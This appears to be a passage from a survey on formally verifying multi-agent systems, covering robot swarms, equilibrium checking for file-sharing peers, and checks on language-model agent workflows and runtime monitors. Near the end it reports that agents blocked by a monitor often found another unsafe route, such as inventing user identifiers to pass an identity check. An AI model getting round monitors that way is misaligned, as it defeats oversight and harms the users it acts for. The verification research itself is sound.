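"Fails for every size" also means only that a swarm of each size has at least one failing run. In the run that Kouvaros and Lomuscio describe for three robots, two go east and the third goes west. If each robot picks one of the four headings at random, the chance that one robot goes the opposite way from all the rest is 3/16 for three robots and about 1 in 10²² for 40. Larger swarms can fail in other ways, and Dixon and colleagues report that simulated ones sometimes lose coherence. But the parameterised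 verdict doesn't show how often swarms of a given size fail, which a designer choosing between sizes would want to know.

All of these models also assume that every robot works. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2017) drop this assumption in *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* by building faulty behaviour into the template from which the model generates its robots. They then check whether the goal holds in every swarm where the ratio of faulty to working robots is below a given threshold. If the threshold were 1/3, the guarantee would cover a swarm of five with one faulty robot and a swarm of 100 with 20. In a case study, they identify such a threshold for the alpha algorithm. *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, by Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano, presents a procedure that computes the largest tolerable ratio, so the user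 no longer has to propose a threshold.

A threshold like this makes sense only for a goal that the swarm meets when nothing is broken. The connectivity goal in the 2015 model doesn't qualify, because it fails with three working robots. The ratio also doesn't help identify which robots are faulty, a problem that comes up again with the gold-mining agents.

### From the model to real robots

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, examined one swarm with a formal model, two simulators and real robots. It does not use the alpha algorithm. Five robots work in a public cloakroom, an arena 3.7 metres square, where they wander about in search of platforms carrying people's belongings and take them to a deposit area along one wall. The requirements include:

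- No robot may ever enter a red zone in front of the fire exit.
- No more than one robot at a time may enter the amber zone around it.
- Fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the deposit area at any time, where stationary means not having moved for over 10 seconds. In a swarm of five, a single stationary robot is already 20%.

The low-fidelity simulator uses simplified physics, its robots recognise every object perfectly, and platforms vanish once delivered. The high-fidelity simulator models friction, collisions and noise, and runs the same code as the physical robots. Abeywickrama and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in the low-fidelity simulator, 10 in the high-fidelity one and 5 with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds.

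Dixon and colleagues derived the alpha grids from the robots' rule, so the checker could find runs that nobody had seen. Abeywickrama and colleagues instead filled their formal model with averaged data from the simulators and checked it with PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. An exhaustive check covers every run of such a model, but the model only summarizes the simulations, and the robots may have runs that the simulations never produced.

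All the levels agreed that the swarm violates the fire-exit requirement. In the model built from low-fidelity data, the counterexample reaches the red zone at time step 11. The levels disagreed about how bad the problem is. A robot was in the red zone at 14 of the 200 time steps in that model, or 7%, and at 46 of them, or 23%, in the model built from high-fidelity data. The real robots did worse still:

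| Average time per 200-second trial | High-fidelity simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

Abeywickrama and colleagues had expected some variation, because the robots move at random and small inaccuracies in the simulation add up over a trial. Five trials are too few to tell how much of the difference is due to chance, and more would have been expensive. The cameras sometimes lost sight of a robot, for example when it was under a platform, and once for 22.8 seconds. The researchers filled these gaps with the nearest recorded position, which could have made the figures too high or too low. Still, all three measures were worse on the real robots than in simulation, and the time with more than one robot in the amber zone was four times as long.

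The formal work was still useful for the design. It showed that the robots in the low-fidelity simulation spent more time avoiding collisions than doing their jobs, which could lead to livelock. The verification engineers also prompted the designers to add a separate state for dropping off a platform, which the low-fidelity simulation lacked.

An engineer can fairly easily test whether a failure found in a model also happens on real robots by setting up the same situation. A successful check applies to the real robots only if everything the model leaves out is harmless. In the cloakroom case, the simplest simulation gave the best results. Under a rule allowing robots to spend up to 10% of the time in the red zone, the swarm would have passed in that simulation, but the real robots spent more than a third of their time there.

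## What file-sharing peers do when each pursues its own goal

A check of what the railway controller can guarantee covers everything the train could do, including behaviour that defeats the train's own purpose. In *Rational Verification*, Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues (2016) ask instead what a system does if each agent sensibly pursues its own goal. Their example is eBay auctions, which close at a fixed deadline, so many bidders wait until the last possible moment to bid, which is known as sniping. A model of everything bidders could do includes sniping, but only the bidders' incentives explain why it is common.

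Rational verification checks whether a temporal-logic formula holds on the runs that arise when the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Wooldridge and colleagues argue that when agents act for different owners, no single standard of correctness applies to the whole system. This seems too strong, because their method takes a formula about the whole system as an input. Whoever runs a file-sharing network can have a collective goal for it even if none of the peers shares that goal.

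### Two peers

Their main example, which they take from work by Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig in 2010, has two peers, A and B. At each step, each peer either uploads or tries to download, and it can't do both. A download succeeds only if the other peer is uploading at that step. Each peer wants to download successfully infinitely often:

- A's goal: G F (down_A ∧ up_B)
- B's goal: G F (down_B ∧ up_A)

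The collective goal is for both formulas to hold. An agent in this theory either reaches its goal or doesn't, so a peer that downloads infinitely often cannot gain from any change.

| Strategies | A's goal | B's goal | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always try to download | fails | fails | yes |
| Both alternate in step (both upload, then both download) | fails | fails | no |
| Both alternate out of step (one uploads while the other downloads) | holds | holds | yes |
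| A always uploads, B always downloads | fails | holds | yes |

In the first row, neither peer ever uploads. If only A started uploading, B would benefit but A would still have nobody to download from. In the second row, A could do better by downloading at every step, since B uploads at every other step. Taking turns therefore works only if the peers upload at different steps.

The last row is an equilibrium in which only B gets what it wants. B has no reason to change its behaviour, and A can't gain by changing its own because B never uploads. This contradicts the claim by Wooldridge and colleagues that every equilibrium of this game satisfies either both peers or neither.

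The strategies in the table ignore what the other peer does. Peers that react to each other have many more equilibria. Suppose they agree on a sequence of moves, and each will stop uploading forever if the other departs from it. A peer that breaks the agreement may get one extra download but no more after that, so it misses its goal of downloading infinitely often. This threat can make any repeating sequence the outcome of an equilibrium, even the pointless one in which both always upload. That includes alternating in step, although the plain strategies in the second row are not an equilibrium.

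In this small game, equilibrium checking gives the same answers as ordinary model checking, because every repeating run comes from some equilibrium, and an LTL formula that fails on some run of a finite model also fails on a repeating one. The assumption that agents are rational excludes runs only when some agent can secure its goal whatever the others do.

### The questions a checker can answer

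Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge (2017), in *From Model Checking to Equilibrium Checking*, define four questions:

| Name | Question | Answer for the two peers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Emptiness | Is there any Nash equilibrium? | yes |
| E-Nash | Does the property hold in some equilibrium? | yes, for "both download infinitely often" |
| A-Nash | Does the property hold in every equilibrium? | no, for the same property |
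| NE-Membership | Do these particular strategies form an equilibrium? | yes for alternating out of step, no for alternating in step |

A "yes" to E-Nash means that the peers have suitable strategies that neither has a reason to leave, but they might settle into never uploading instead. A-Nash gives a stronger assurance, but only if an equilibrium exists. At the fork in the railway line, for example, the train and the controller choose at the same moment. If the controller wants to send the train the wrong way, one of them would always have preferred the other track, so there is no equilibrium in strategies that don't use chance. "Every equilibrium is safe" is then true only because there are none. *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) addresses the same difficulty in games where agents maximise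 a long-run average. It proposes checking the property against strategies that come as close to equilibrium as possible.

NE-Membership is usually the easiest of the four. EAGLE, the prototype tool that Wooldridge and colleagues describe, handles only NE-Membership. The user supplies the agents, their goals and their strategies, and it checks whether any agent could do better by changing its strategy. Wooldridge and colleagues used EAGLE to check the first two rows of the table of peer strategies.

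### How EVE finds an equilibrium

EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment, finds the strategies itself. Gutierrez and colleagues built it to answer the first three questions for agents with LTL goals. It uses the fact that agents who reach their goals have no reason to deviate, so an equilibrium only needs to deter those who don't reach theirs.

EVE first translates each agent's goal into a parity condition. A parity condition labels every state with a whole number, and the goal holds if the smallest number that appears infinitely often is even. For peer A, a state gets 0 if A has just downloaded successfully and 1 otherwise. If A downloads infinitely often, the smallest number that appears infinitely often is 0, so the goal holds. If the downloads eventually stop, only 1 appears infinitely often, so the goal fails. More complicated goals need more numbers, and EVE may also have to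 add states to the model to track progress towards them.

**Finding where threats work.** For each agent, EVE then solves a game in which all the other agents work together to stop that agent from reaching its goal. As in the railway crossing example, the question is what a coalition can guarantee. The agent's punishment region is the set of states from which the others can succeed. For either peer, this region contains every state, because the other peer can always stop uploading.

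**Searching for a run.** EVE now guesses which agents will reach their goals. For each guess, it does the following:

1. It treats all the remaining agents as losers and keeps only the states that lie in every loser's punishment region.
2. It removes any joint move from which a loser could escape its region by choosing a different action.
3. It searches what is left for a run on which all the supposed winners reach their goals.

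If EVE finds such a run, it can also construct strategies in which everyone follows the run and, if a loser departs from it, the others switch to punishing that agent. If no guess produces a run, the game has no equilibrium. With *n* agents there are 2 to the power *n* guesses, so there are four for two peers. For the guess that both win, the search can return the run where they alternate out of step. For the guess that only B wins, it can return the run where A always uploads and B always downloads.

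To solve E-Nash, EVE also requires the run to satisfy the given property. For A-Nash, it searches for an equilibrium that violates the property and returns "yes" if there isn't one.

### The case studies

Gutierrez and colleagues compare EVE with MCMAS and PRALINE, another tool for computing equilibria. They chose their case studies to measure speed rather than to solve practical problems.

One study models servers that keep copies of the same data. Each server is either serving clients or "gossiping", which means exchanging updates with the others. A server that is serving clients may switch to gossiping at any time. If at least two are gossiping, they return to serving at the next step. Each server's goal is to gossip infinitely often.

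The assumption of rationality does make a difference here. The model has a run where every server serves clients forever and none gossips, but no equilibrium produces it, because any server could switch to gossiping and the others couldn't stop it. So in every equilibrium, all the servers gossip infinitely often. Gutierrez and colleagues also use EVE to confirm that in every equilibrium some server is serving clients infinitely often. This would hold even without assuming rationality, because the rules already prevent the servers from all gossiping forever.

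In the other study, agents queue for access to a shared data item. When an agent's turn comes, the others vote on its request. If a majority agrees, it gets access and the queue starts again from the front. If not, the turn passes to the next agent. The last agent in the queue gets access without needing a majority. Each agent's goal is to get access infinitely often.

Gutierrez and colleagues report that every agent gets this in every equilibrium, but that doesn't follow from the rules as they describe them. If all the agents always vote no, only the last one ever gets access. The others can't get access by voting differently, because they vote only on other agents' requests, so this is an equilibrium in which all but one fail. Either the model they checked has a further rule or the reported answer is wrong.

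The table gives some of the running times, with a limit of two hours per check.

| Model | Question | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip, 4 servers | Non-Emptiness | 0.4 s | 0.8 s | 761 s |
| Gossip, 4 servers | E-Nash | 3.5 s | 548 s | 3,258 s |
| Gossip, 6 servers | Non-Emptiness | 17 s | 255 s | timed out |
| Gossip, 6 servers | E-Nash | 634 s | timed out | timed out |
| Gossip, 8 servers | Non-Emptiness | 4,697 s | timed out | timed out |
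| Gossip, 8 servers | E-Nash | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| Queue, 5 agents | Non-Emptiness | 1.4 s | 6.9 s | 1,729 s |
| Queue, 5 agents | E-Nash | 2.7 s | 1,547 s | 6,591 s |
| Queue, 8 agents | Non-Emptiness | 167 s | timed out | timed out |
| Queue, 8 agents | E-Nash | 486 s | timed out | timed out |

MCMAS was the fastest with two or three agents, but EVE scaled much better. Still, EVE took well over an hour to determine whether the gossip model with eight servers has an equilibrium, even though that model has only 256 states. The alpha-algorithm models of the robot swarm had millions of states, but checking them didn't require considering what each robot would gain by breaking its rule.

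Gutierrez and colleagues also ran EVE on the warehouse robots that cross a grid to opposite corners, with randomly placed obstacles. The average time to look for an equilibrium without a crash rose from 1.6 seconds on a 4×4 grid to 22.5 seconds on a 5×5 grid. Much of this increase comes from the model storing positions in binary. Four columns need two digits and five need three, and the formula for "the robots never share a square" compares positions digit by digit.

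The tools sometimes disagree about whether an equilibrium exists. In one three-player game, EVE found an equilibrium and the other two tools found none. EVE's strategies can depend on the actions agents took, while the other tools' strategies depend only on the states the system passed through. If two agents' deviations can lead to the same state, the other agents can't tell from the states alone whom to punish. In another game, MCMAS found equilibria in the smaller versions but missed them in a version with 12 states, because it considers only strategies without memory. A report that a system has no equilibrium therefore needs to specify which strategies the tool considered.

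### How hard the problem is

With LTL goals, Non-Emptiness, E-Nash and A-Nash are all 2EXPTIME-complete, even with only two agents. In the worst case, the time needed grows doubly exponentially with the input size *n*, like 2 to the power 2 to the power *n*, which is 256 for *n* = 3 and over four billion for *n* = 5. Most of that time goes into translating the agents' goals, so long formulas add more time than large models do. Gutierrez and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments, where building the parity game took much longer than solving it.

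*On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) shows that E-Nash takes much less computation when goals are simpler, such as GR(1) goals. A GR(1) ("general reactivity of rank 1") formula requires that if certain things happen infinitely often, then certain other things do too. An example is "If B is online infinitely often, A downloads infinitely often". The two peers' original goals also have this form, with nothing in the "if" part.

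The other kind is a mean-payoff goal, where an agent wants the highest possible long-run average of some reward.

| Agents' goals | Property to check | Difficulty of E-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| Any LTL formula | Any LTL formula | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | Any LTL formula | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time if the number of agents is fixed |
| Mean payoff | Any LTL formula | PSPACE-complete |
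| Mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

If a problem is NP-complete, a proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. The two peers' goals and the collective property are all GR(1), so the question falls into the row with the lowest computational complexity.

Mean payoffs also distinguish outcomes that are equivalent under yes-or-no goals. If a peer earns 1 for each successful download, its payoff is the share of steps at which it downloads. Only one peer can succeed at any step, so the two payoffs add up to at most 1. Taking turns gives each peer 1/2, while A uploading forever gives A 0 and B 1. Both outcomes have the same total, so a designer has no reason to prefer taking turns when maximising only the sum, but does when maximising the worse-off peer's payoff. The 2022 paper covers both aims and shows that finding such outcomes is PSPACE-complete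 when the run must also satisfy an LTL property.

With partial information and more than two agents, even whether an equilibrium exists is undecidable. EVE avoids this by assuming that every agent sees the whole state and all past actions. In a real file-sharing network, a peer typically doesn't know what most of the others are exchanging, so it may not notice that a peer has deviated or know which one did. EVE also excludes randomized strategies.

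### Writing the program for one peer

A software company that distributes a file-sharing program controls its own peers but not the others. Brice and colleagues study this situation in games where agents take turns and one agent, the Leader, has a known strategy. They ask whether the Leader reaches its goal whenever the other agents respond rationally.

The same question applies to the two peers. Suppose the company's program controls A and alternates between uploading and downloading, whatever B does. B can then download at every step and never upload. This is a rational response because B reaches its goal, but A gets nothing. Now suppose that A alternates but stops uploading for good if B ever fails to upload on A's turn to download. B can then download infinitely often only by uploading on every one of those turns, so every rational response by B also achieves A's goal.

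The rule relies on a threat, and some threats aren't believable because carrying them out would stop the punishing agents from meeting their own goals. Nash equilibrium allows such threats. Subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is stricter, excludes them by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium from every point that play could reach, including points after a deviation. This wouldn't remove the two peers' bad equilibria. If both stop uploading, neither gains by being the only one to start again, so the threat to stop is believable in this sense.

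For parity goals, Brice and colleagues show that the Leader's question is coNP-complete under both concepts, so a "no" answer has a short proof, but no known method is always fast. If each agent must instead keep a resource such as money or fuel from running out, the question is undecidable. Checking whether given strategies form an equilibrium takes polynomial time for most of the goals they consider.

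### Penalties in a household electricity protocol

The designer can also change the incentives. Wooldridge and colleagues mention taxes that make undesirable equilibria unattractive, and information that changes what agents expect. Chen, Forejt, Kwiatkowska, Parker and Simaitis examined a penalty of this kind in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems* (2012), using a model checker that became PRISM-games. PRISM-games extends PRISM, the probabilistic checker from the cloakroom study, to systems where some events are random and others are choices by competing agents.

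One case study is a protocol by Hildmann and Saffre for households that share a local electricity supply. Households need to run appliances at random times, more often at some hours than at others. The cost of running an appliance for one step equals the number of appliances running in the whole network. Before starting an appliance, a household checks the current cost. If the cost is below an agreed limit, the household starts the appliance. Otherwise, it does so only with an agreed probability. A household's payoff is how much use it gets from its appliances relative to what it pays.

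Each household that ignores the limit passes part of the cost on to its neighbours. Suppose three appliances are running and each costs 3, for a total of 9. Starting a fourth raises the cost of each to 4 and the total to 16. The household that started it pays 4 of the additional 7, and the others pay the remaining 3.

Chen and colleagues modelled networks of two to seven households over three days of 16 steps each. They calculated the expected payoff when all the households follow the protocol. Then they let some households ignore the limit while the rest obeyed it, and used the checker to find the best strategy for those who could deviate. The protocol works well if everyone follows it, but it isn't an equilibrium, because the checker found that these households could raise their expected payoff by deviating.

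To fix this, Chen and colleagues allowed the network manager to cancel one running appliance per step whenever the cost exceeds the limit. With this penalty in the model, households no longer had an incentive to break away from the others. The manager doesn't need to know who broke the rule, which is useful because a household that starts an appliance above the limit may be following the rule, which allows this with an agreed probability.

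This analysis compared what households get by following the protocol with what they could get by deviating, rather than searching for equilibria as EVE does. One profitable deviation is enough to show that a protocol is not an equilibrium. Gutierrez and colleagues note that PRISM-games gained support for reasoning about equilibria only later.

### Whether agents play equilibria

These results depend on the agents behaving as the theory assumes. An agent may fail to find its best strategy, or may expect the others to follow a different equilibrium. If agents can coordinate, the analysis may also need a stricter notion, strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group of agents could all benefit by changing their strategies together. Two peers who never upload are not in a strong Nash equilibrium, because they could both gain by taking turns uploading.

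*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* provides some direct evidence about language-model agents. It tests agents running on two models in auctions and bargaining, with 30 trials per condition. In the auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so an agent can't do better than to bid exactly what the item is worth to it, whatever the others bid. Bidding less risks losing the item at a price worth paying, and bidding more risks overpaying.

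Agents running on one model bid their true value in every trial, while those running on the other did so in 3.3% of trials. The theory predicts the same behaviour for both, so its accuracy depends on which model an agent runs on.

The second figure understates how rational the agents were. Their bids were usually close to the true value, and the item went to the bidder who valued it most in every trial with both models. In this kind of auction, a bid that is slightly off does not reduce the bidder's payoff unless it changes who wins. A definition of equilibrium that tolerates small errors would fit these agents better than the exact one.

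An auction like this is also an easy test, because each agent can find its best bid without predicting what the others will do. The two peers have a harder problem, because uploading now and then is worthwhile only if the other peer reciprocates, and even two willing peers have to upload at different times. The study didn't test games of this kind. It included a task in which three agents had to divide resources fairly, but only 4.2% of those trials succeeded, too few to support conclusions about how the agents reason.

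The study also tested limits on what the agents could do. In the bargaining task, a fixed format for offers and replies raised the share of negotiations that ended in agreement from about 97% for one model and 93% for the other to 100% for both, which is only one or two more agreements per model in 30 trials. A program that checked each message against the rules before delivering it also made the outcomes less variable. Such a program can reject an offer that breaks the rules, but it can't make an agent choose a good offer among those the rules permit.

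Language-model agents may depart from equilibrium for a systematic reason. The study suggests that models trained on human feedback learn to be agreeable and may therefore concede too early. It also cites Davidson and colleagues, who found that models often accept offers when they have a better option. Such an agent might keep uploading to a peer that never uploads in return, even when it could do better elsewhere. Checking A-Nash does not guard against such mistakes, because it covers only runs on which no agent could gain by acting differently. If a property must hold even when agents act against their own interests, the designer needs to check it on every run.

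## Checking the workflows of language-model agents

A language-model agent can write almost any text at any step, which makes it hard to check every run. Many teams of such agents, however, follow a workflow in which a developer has fixed which step may follow which. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks this order and ignores the text.

In one example, a team of agents sorts emails by urgency and answers them. The developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step, so those drafts are never sent. A test with only urgent emails would miss the fault because replies to them still go out, but a search of the workflow graph finds it before any model runs.

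### From program to graph

Agentproof reads workflows from four frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents. Each framework describes the order of steps differently:

- In LangGraph, the developer declares the steps and the connections between them.
- In CrewAI, the developer lists tasks, and the order depends on whether the agents work in sequence or under a manager.
- In AutoGen, agents speak in turn, and the graph records who may speak after whom.
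- In Google ADK, the developer nests agents inside sequences, parallel groups and loops, which Agentproof flattens into one graph.

Each node of the resulting graph has a kind, such as language-model step, tool, human, or router, which chooses the next branch. Agentproof then runs six structural checks:

| Check | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Exit reachability | A path leads from the entry to every exit |
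| Reverse reachability | From every step that the workflow can reach, some path leads to an exit |
| Dead ends | Every step except an exit has a next step |
| Router shape | Every connection out of a router is conditional |
| Human gate | At least one step belongs to a human |
| Tool declaration | Every tool step names its tools |

Reverse reachability does not guarantee that the workflow ends, because the agents may keep choosing a loop instead of the exit. When a check fails, Agentproof can return a path as a counterexample, such as the one a normal-priority email takes from the entry to the unconnected draft.

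General-purpose model checkers can find the same faults, but someone first has to describe the workflow in the checker's language, which takes about 60 lines for the eight-node email workflow. Agentproof avoids this step by extracting a graph of the workflow, but its results depend on the accuracy of that graph. In 27 tests with simplified stand-ins for the frameworks, it found every node and connection. It is weaker at identifying which steps are done by people. In LangGraph, it looks for "human" in a step's name, so it would classify a step called "manager_approval" as a language-model step and might raise a false alarm. It could also classify a language-model step called "humanize_text" as a human one, which is worse because a missing approval would go unnoticed.

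### One rule on four steps

The human-gate check only requires a human somewhere in the workflow. A designer usually wants something more specific, such as "a human must approve before the agents send an email". Consider a workflow with four steps, leaving out the entry and exit:

- Draft: an agent writes the email. Router follows.
- Router: another agent decides whether the email is routine. Routine emails go straight to Send, and the rest go to Approve.
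- Approve: a person reads the email. Send follows.
- Send: a tool sends it.

The rule corresponds to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads events one at a time. This one has three states and starts in "waiting". From there, Approve moves it to "approved", Send moves it to "violated", and any other event leaves it in "waiting". Once it reaches "approved" or "violated", it stays there.

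The checker follows the graph and the automaton together and records each pair of step and state that it reaches:

| Path | State of the automaton at the end |
|---|---|
| Draft | waiting |
| Draft, Router | waiting |
| Draft, Router, Approve | approved |
| Draft, Router, Approve, Send | approved |
| Draft, Router, Send | violated |

Four steps and three states give at most twelve pairs, and the search reaches five of them. The last row is the counterexample. If the developer removes the connection from Router to Send, the workflow satisfies the rule.

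Agentproof compiles its temporal rules into automata and searches the pairs in this way, but its rule language cannot directly express "not before". Its optional path check for approvals deletes all the human steps from the graph and tests whether the sensitive tool is still reachable. Here the path Draft, Router, Send remains, so the verdict is the same.

Both methods have limitations. A path through Approve shows that a person was consulted, but not that the person agreed. One approval also covers every later step, so if the workflow continued from Send to a step that drafts and sends a follow-up, the follow-up would not need separate approval.

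The rule language has seven forms, including "never *a*", "*b* within *k* steps of *a*", and *a* -> F *b*, where F again means "eventually". No finite log can show that a plain "eventually" has been violated, so the automaton for the last form reports a violation only if *a* happens a second time before *b*. Xavier and colleagues use this form for their deploy approval policy, "deploy -> F approve". Taken literally, the policy lets the agents put software into service first and get approval afterwards. If they deploy only once, the automaton reports no violation even if approval never comes. Xavier and colleagues report that all 15 of their test policies fit the language and that none needs operators about the past, but a requirement of prior approval does not fit it directly. They acknowledge that they wrote both the language and the policies, which makes a good fit likely.

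### What the checks found

Xavier and colleagues wrote the 18 test workflows themselves and deliberately included typical faults. Five have structural defects, and Agentproof found all of these defects. Two workflows have dead ends, one has a router with unconditional connections, and one has a tool step without tools. In the fifth, a team of brainstorming agents takes turns forever because no path leads to the exit.

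Ten of the 18 workflows have no human step. Xavier and colleagues class one of these findings as a false alarm and some as arguable. They report a precision of 0.75 for the check, which, with one false alarm, implies only three clear violations. They designed the set of workflows around known faults, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often real workflows are defective.

They also generated ten random traces per workflow and tested the policies on them. Searching the graphs found one violation that the traces missed, a draft email without a human review.

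The structural checks took 0.04 milliseconds on a graph with 50 nodes and about 105 milliseconds on one with 5,000. The test workflows have only 5 to 12 nodes, and the search for rule violations never involved more than 24 pairs. These searches are far smaller than those for the robot swarm because Agentproof records only which step the workflow has reached.

The checks are fast because they leave out everything the agents write. An agent that invents the figures in a report passes every check, as long as the steps come in the right order. The checks can also raise false alarms, because the search treats every branch as possible, including those that a router would never choose in practice. Xavier and colleagues have not measured how often this happens.

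Parallel work can cause false alarms too. Suppose one branch gets a person's approval while another prepares an attachment, and the email goes out once both finish. The path through the attachment branch contains no human step, so the path check reports a violation even though approval always comes before the email.

### Rules for delegating tasks

Agentproof needs a fixed workflow, but some systems plan only when a request arrives. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) models such a system. A host agent splits a user's request into sub-tasks and delegates them to other agents through the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) and to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In the paper's example, a user asks for a budget and a $1,000 investment. One agent gathers market data, a second calculates the risk,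 and a third makes the investment.

They write 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the life of a sub-task in temporal logic. AG means "always, on every run", AF means "eventually, on every run", and AX means "at the next step, on every run". In simplified form, four of the properties are:

| Property | Formula |
|---|---|
| Every request eventually gets a response | AG (request → AF response) |
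| The host responds only after it has invoked every sub-task | AG (response → all_invoked) |
| A sub-task starts only when those it depends on are complete | AG (invoke → parents_complete) |
| A sub-task in the error state stays there | AG (error → AX error) |

In their case study, Allegrini and colleagues argue in prose that certain properties would protect the system at four points, for example against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. One property requires the host to invoke only validated agents and tools, and they assume that the validation works. They do not report checking any of their 30 properties with a model checker in the case study.

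A model checker would be useful here because the four properties in the table can conflict. Suppose the source of market data fails permanently. The data sub-task stays in the error state and never completes, so the risk calculation never starts. The host may not respond until it has invoked every sub-task, so the user gets no response, not even an error message, which violates the first property. If the model included such a failure and the host could not replace its plan, the checker would return this run as a counterexample.

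### Proving that the steps fit together

A step in a workflow may lack information it needs even when the steps are in the right order. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such gaps using Lean 4, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It checks workflows in three layers.

The first layer covers structure and variables. In one example, four language-model steps search for papers in parallel, and a later step merges the results. No step passes the results out of the parallel branches, so the merging step tries to read variables that do not exist at that point.

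In the second layer, each step has preconditions, which must be true before it runs, and postconditions, which it should make true. A language model writes these conditions from the plain-language instructions for each step. Lean then checks whether earlier steps establish every precondition. In one workflow for repairing software, the instructions for verifying a repair rely on evidence from the step that made it. But each step starts a fresh conversation, and the full evidence is in neither the new conversation nor a saved variable, so the check fails.

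Some conditions apply to the whole workflow. For example, a workflow that answers multiple-choice questions should not let its judgement of one option influence its judgement of the next. Of 40 workflows for answering questions about research papers, 21 failed the second layer. When Wang and colleagues removed the conditions on whole workflows, only 8 still failed.

The proof assumes that if a step's preconditions hold, the language model *can* produce a result that satisfies the postconditions. This assumption, called LLMExec, does not require that the model always will, so a workflow that passes the check is consistent as specified but may still fail often. Wang and colleagues point out that a workflow that fails the check may sometimes produce correct answers.

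The third layer tests the assumption on an actual run by comparing each step's output with its postconditions. If a run fails, a broken postcondition points to the step responsible. The 12 workflows in the main experiments have 1,460 conditions. Lean or another program can check 1,302 of them, for example whether a file contains the specified content. A language model has to judge the other 158 conditions, such as whether there is enough evidence that a repair is complete.

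In one failed run, an agent repairing Django, a web framework, fixed a symptom but missed the cause, which lay further along a chain of imported files. The third layer flagged the verification step, which broke a condition by accepting the repair while some tests still failed, but the wrong diagnosis came earlier. Accepting the repair would also be a decisive error if rejecting it would have led the agents to a working one.

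Wang and colleagues pass such findings to a language model, which revises the workflow so the agents can try again. For the Django problem, the model revised the instructions to have the agent trace the whole chain of errors, and the new repair passed. They also compared this method with revision by a language model without the findings, using paper questions that the agents had first answered wrongly. The agents correctly answered about 22% of these questions after revisions guided by the findings and about 15% after unguided revisions, averaged over five models with 20 questions each.

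### Whether verified workflows work better

For their main comparison, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write workflows and the conditions for them. For each of two benchmarks, they randomly chose three workflows that passed the second layer and three that failed it, and ran all six with five other language models.

| Benchmark | Passing workflows | Failing workflows | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
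| 50 hard programming problems from SWE-bench Verified | 58.27% solved | 43.47% solved | 14.80 points |
| 100 questions about AI papers from ELAIP-Bench | 36.60% correct | 27.53% correct | 9.07 points |

The reported average improvement of 11.94% is the mean of these two differences, in percentage points.

This comparison cannot show that the defects caused the lower scores. Wang and colleagues found that the passing programming workflows also tended to have better retry loops and more precise variable descriptions, so careful writing may explain both why a workflow passes the check and why it performs well. Also, with only three workflows in each group, there would be a 1 in 20 chance of all the passing workflows outscoring all the failing ones even if passing had nothing to do with performance. Running the same six workflows with more models does not solve this problem.

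A smaller experiment gives better evidence about cause. Wang and colleagues repaired the programming workflow with the missing evidence by letting its steps see the earlier conversation, and it then passed the check. The share of problems solved rose from 52% to 62% with GPT-5.2 and from 48% to 60% with GLM-5. They also repaired a workflow for answering questions about papers, in which verdicts on the answer options had been sent to later steps without the reasons for them. Its score with GLM-5 rose from 22% to 43%. These repairs suggest that missing information harmed both workflows, but they don't show how much other kinds of violation matter. The programming test was also small, with only 50 problems, so the ten-point gain with GPT-5.2 amounts to five more problems solved.

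The formal check found something that GPT-5.5 missed when judging the same workflows. GPT-5.5 gave the three passing programming workflows scores of 2, 0 and 8, and the three failing ones 4, 5 and 8. Wang and colleagues found that it often overlooked which information each step could see. Its scores for the paper-question workflows largely agreed with the formal check.

### Monitoring agents as they act

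Because monitors work during a run, they can also handle agents that change their plans. Agentproof uses its automata for monitoring as well. Each tool call or decision advances the automaton, and if the automaton reaches a violation, the system can warn, block the action, halt the run or escalate the matter. Processing 1,000 events took 4 milliseconds. Unlike the graph search, a monitor covers only the path the agents take.

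Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents. Their survey describes systems that intervene at different moments:

- AgentSpec checks rules before an action and can block it. It prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents.
- Agent-C acts while the model is still writing a tool call and steers it towards a permitted one. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the measure of task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.
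- ProbGuard uses earlier traces to estimate the probability of a future violation. In autonomous driving tests, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms.

Preventing unsafe actions does not ensure that agents complete their tasks. In one study of agents that carry out transactions for users, monitors blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When a monitor blocked one unsafe route, the agents often found another, for example by inventing user identifiers to get past an identity check. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax. They warn that the evidence for it comes from a single study, and they give seven of the survey's nine main claims their lowest grade of certainty.

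### Proofs about the networks themselves

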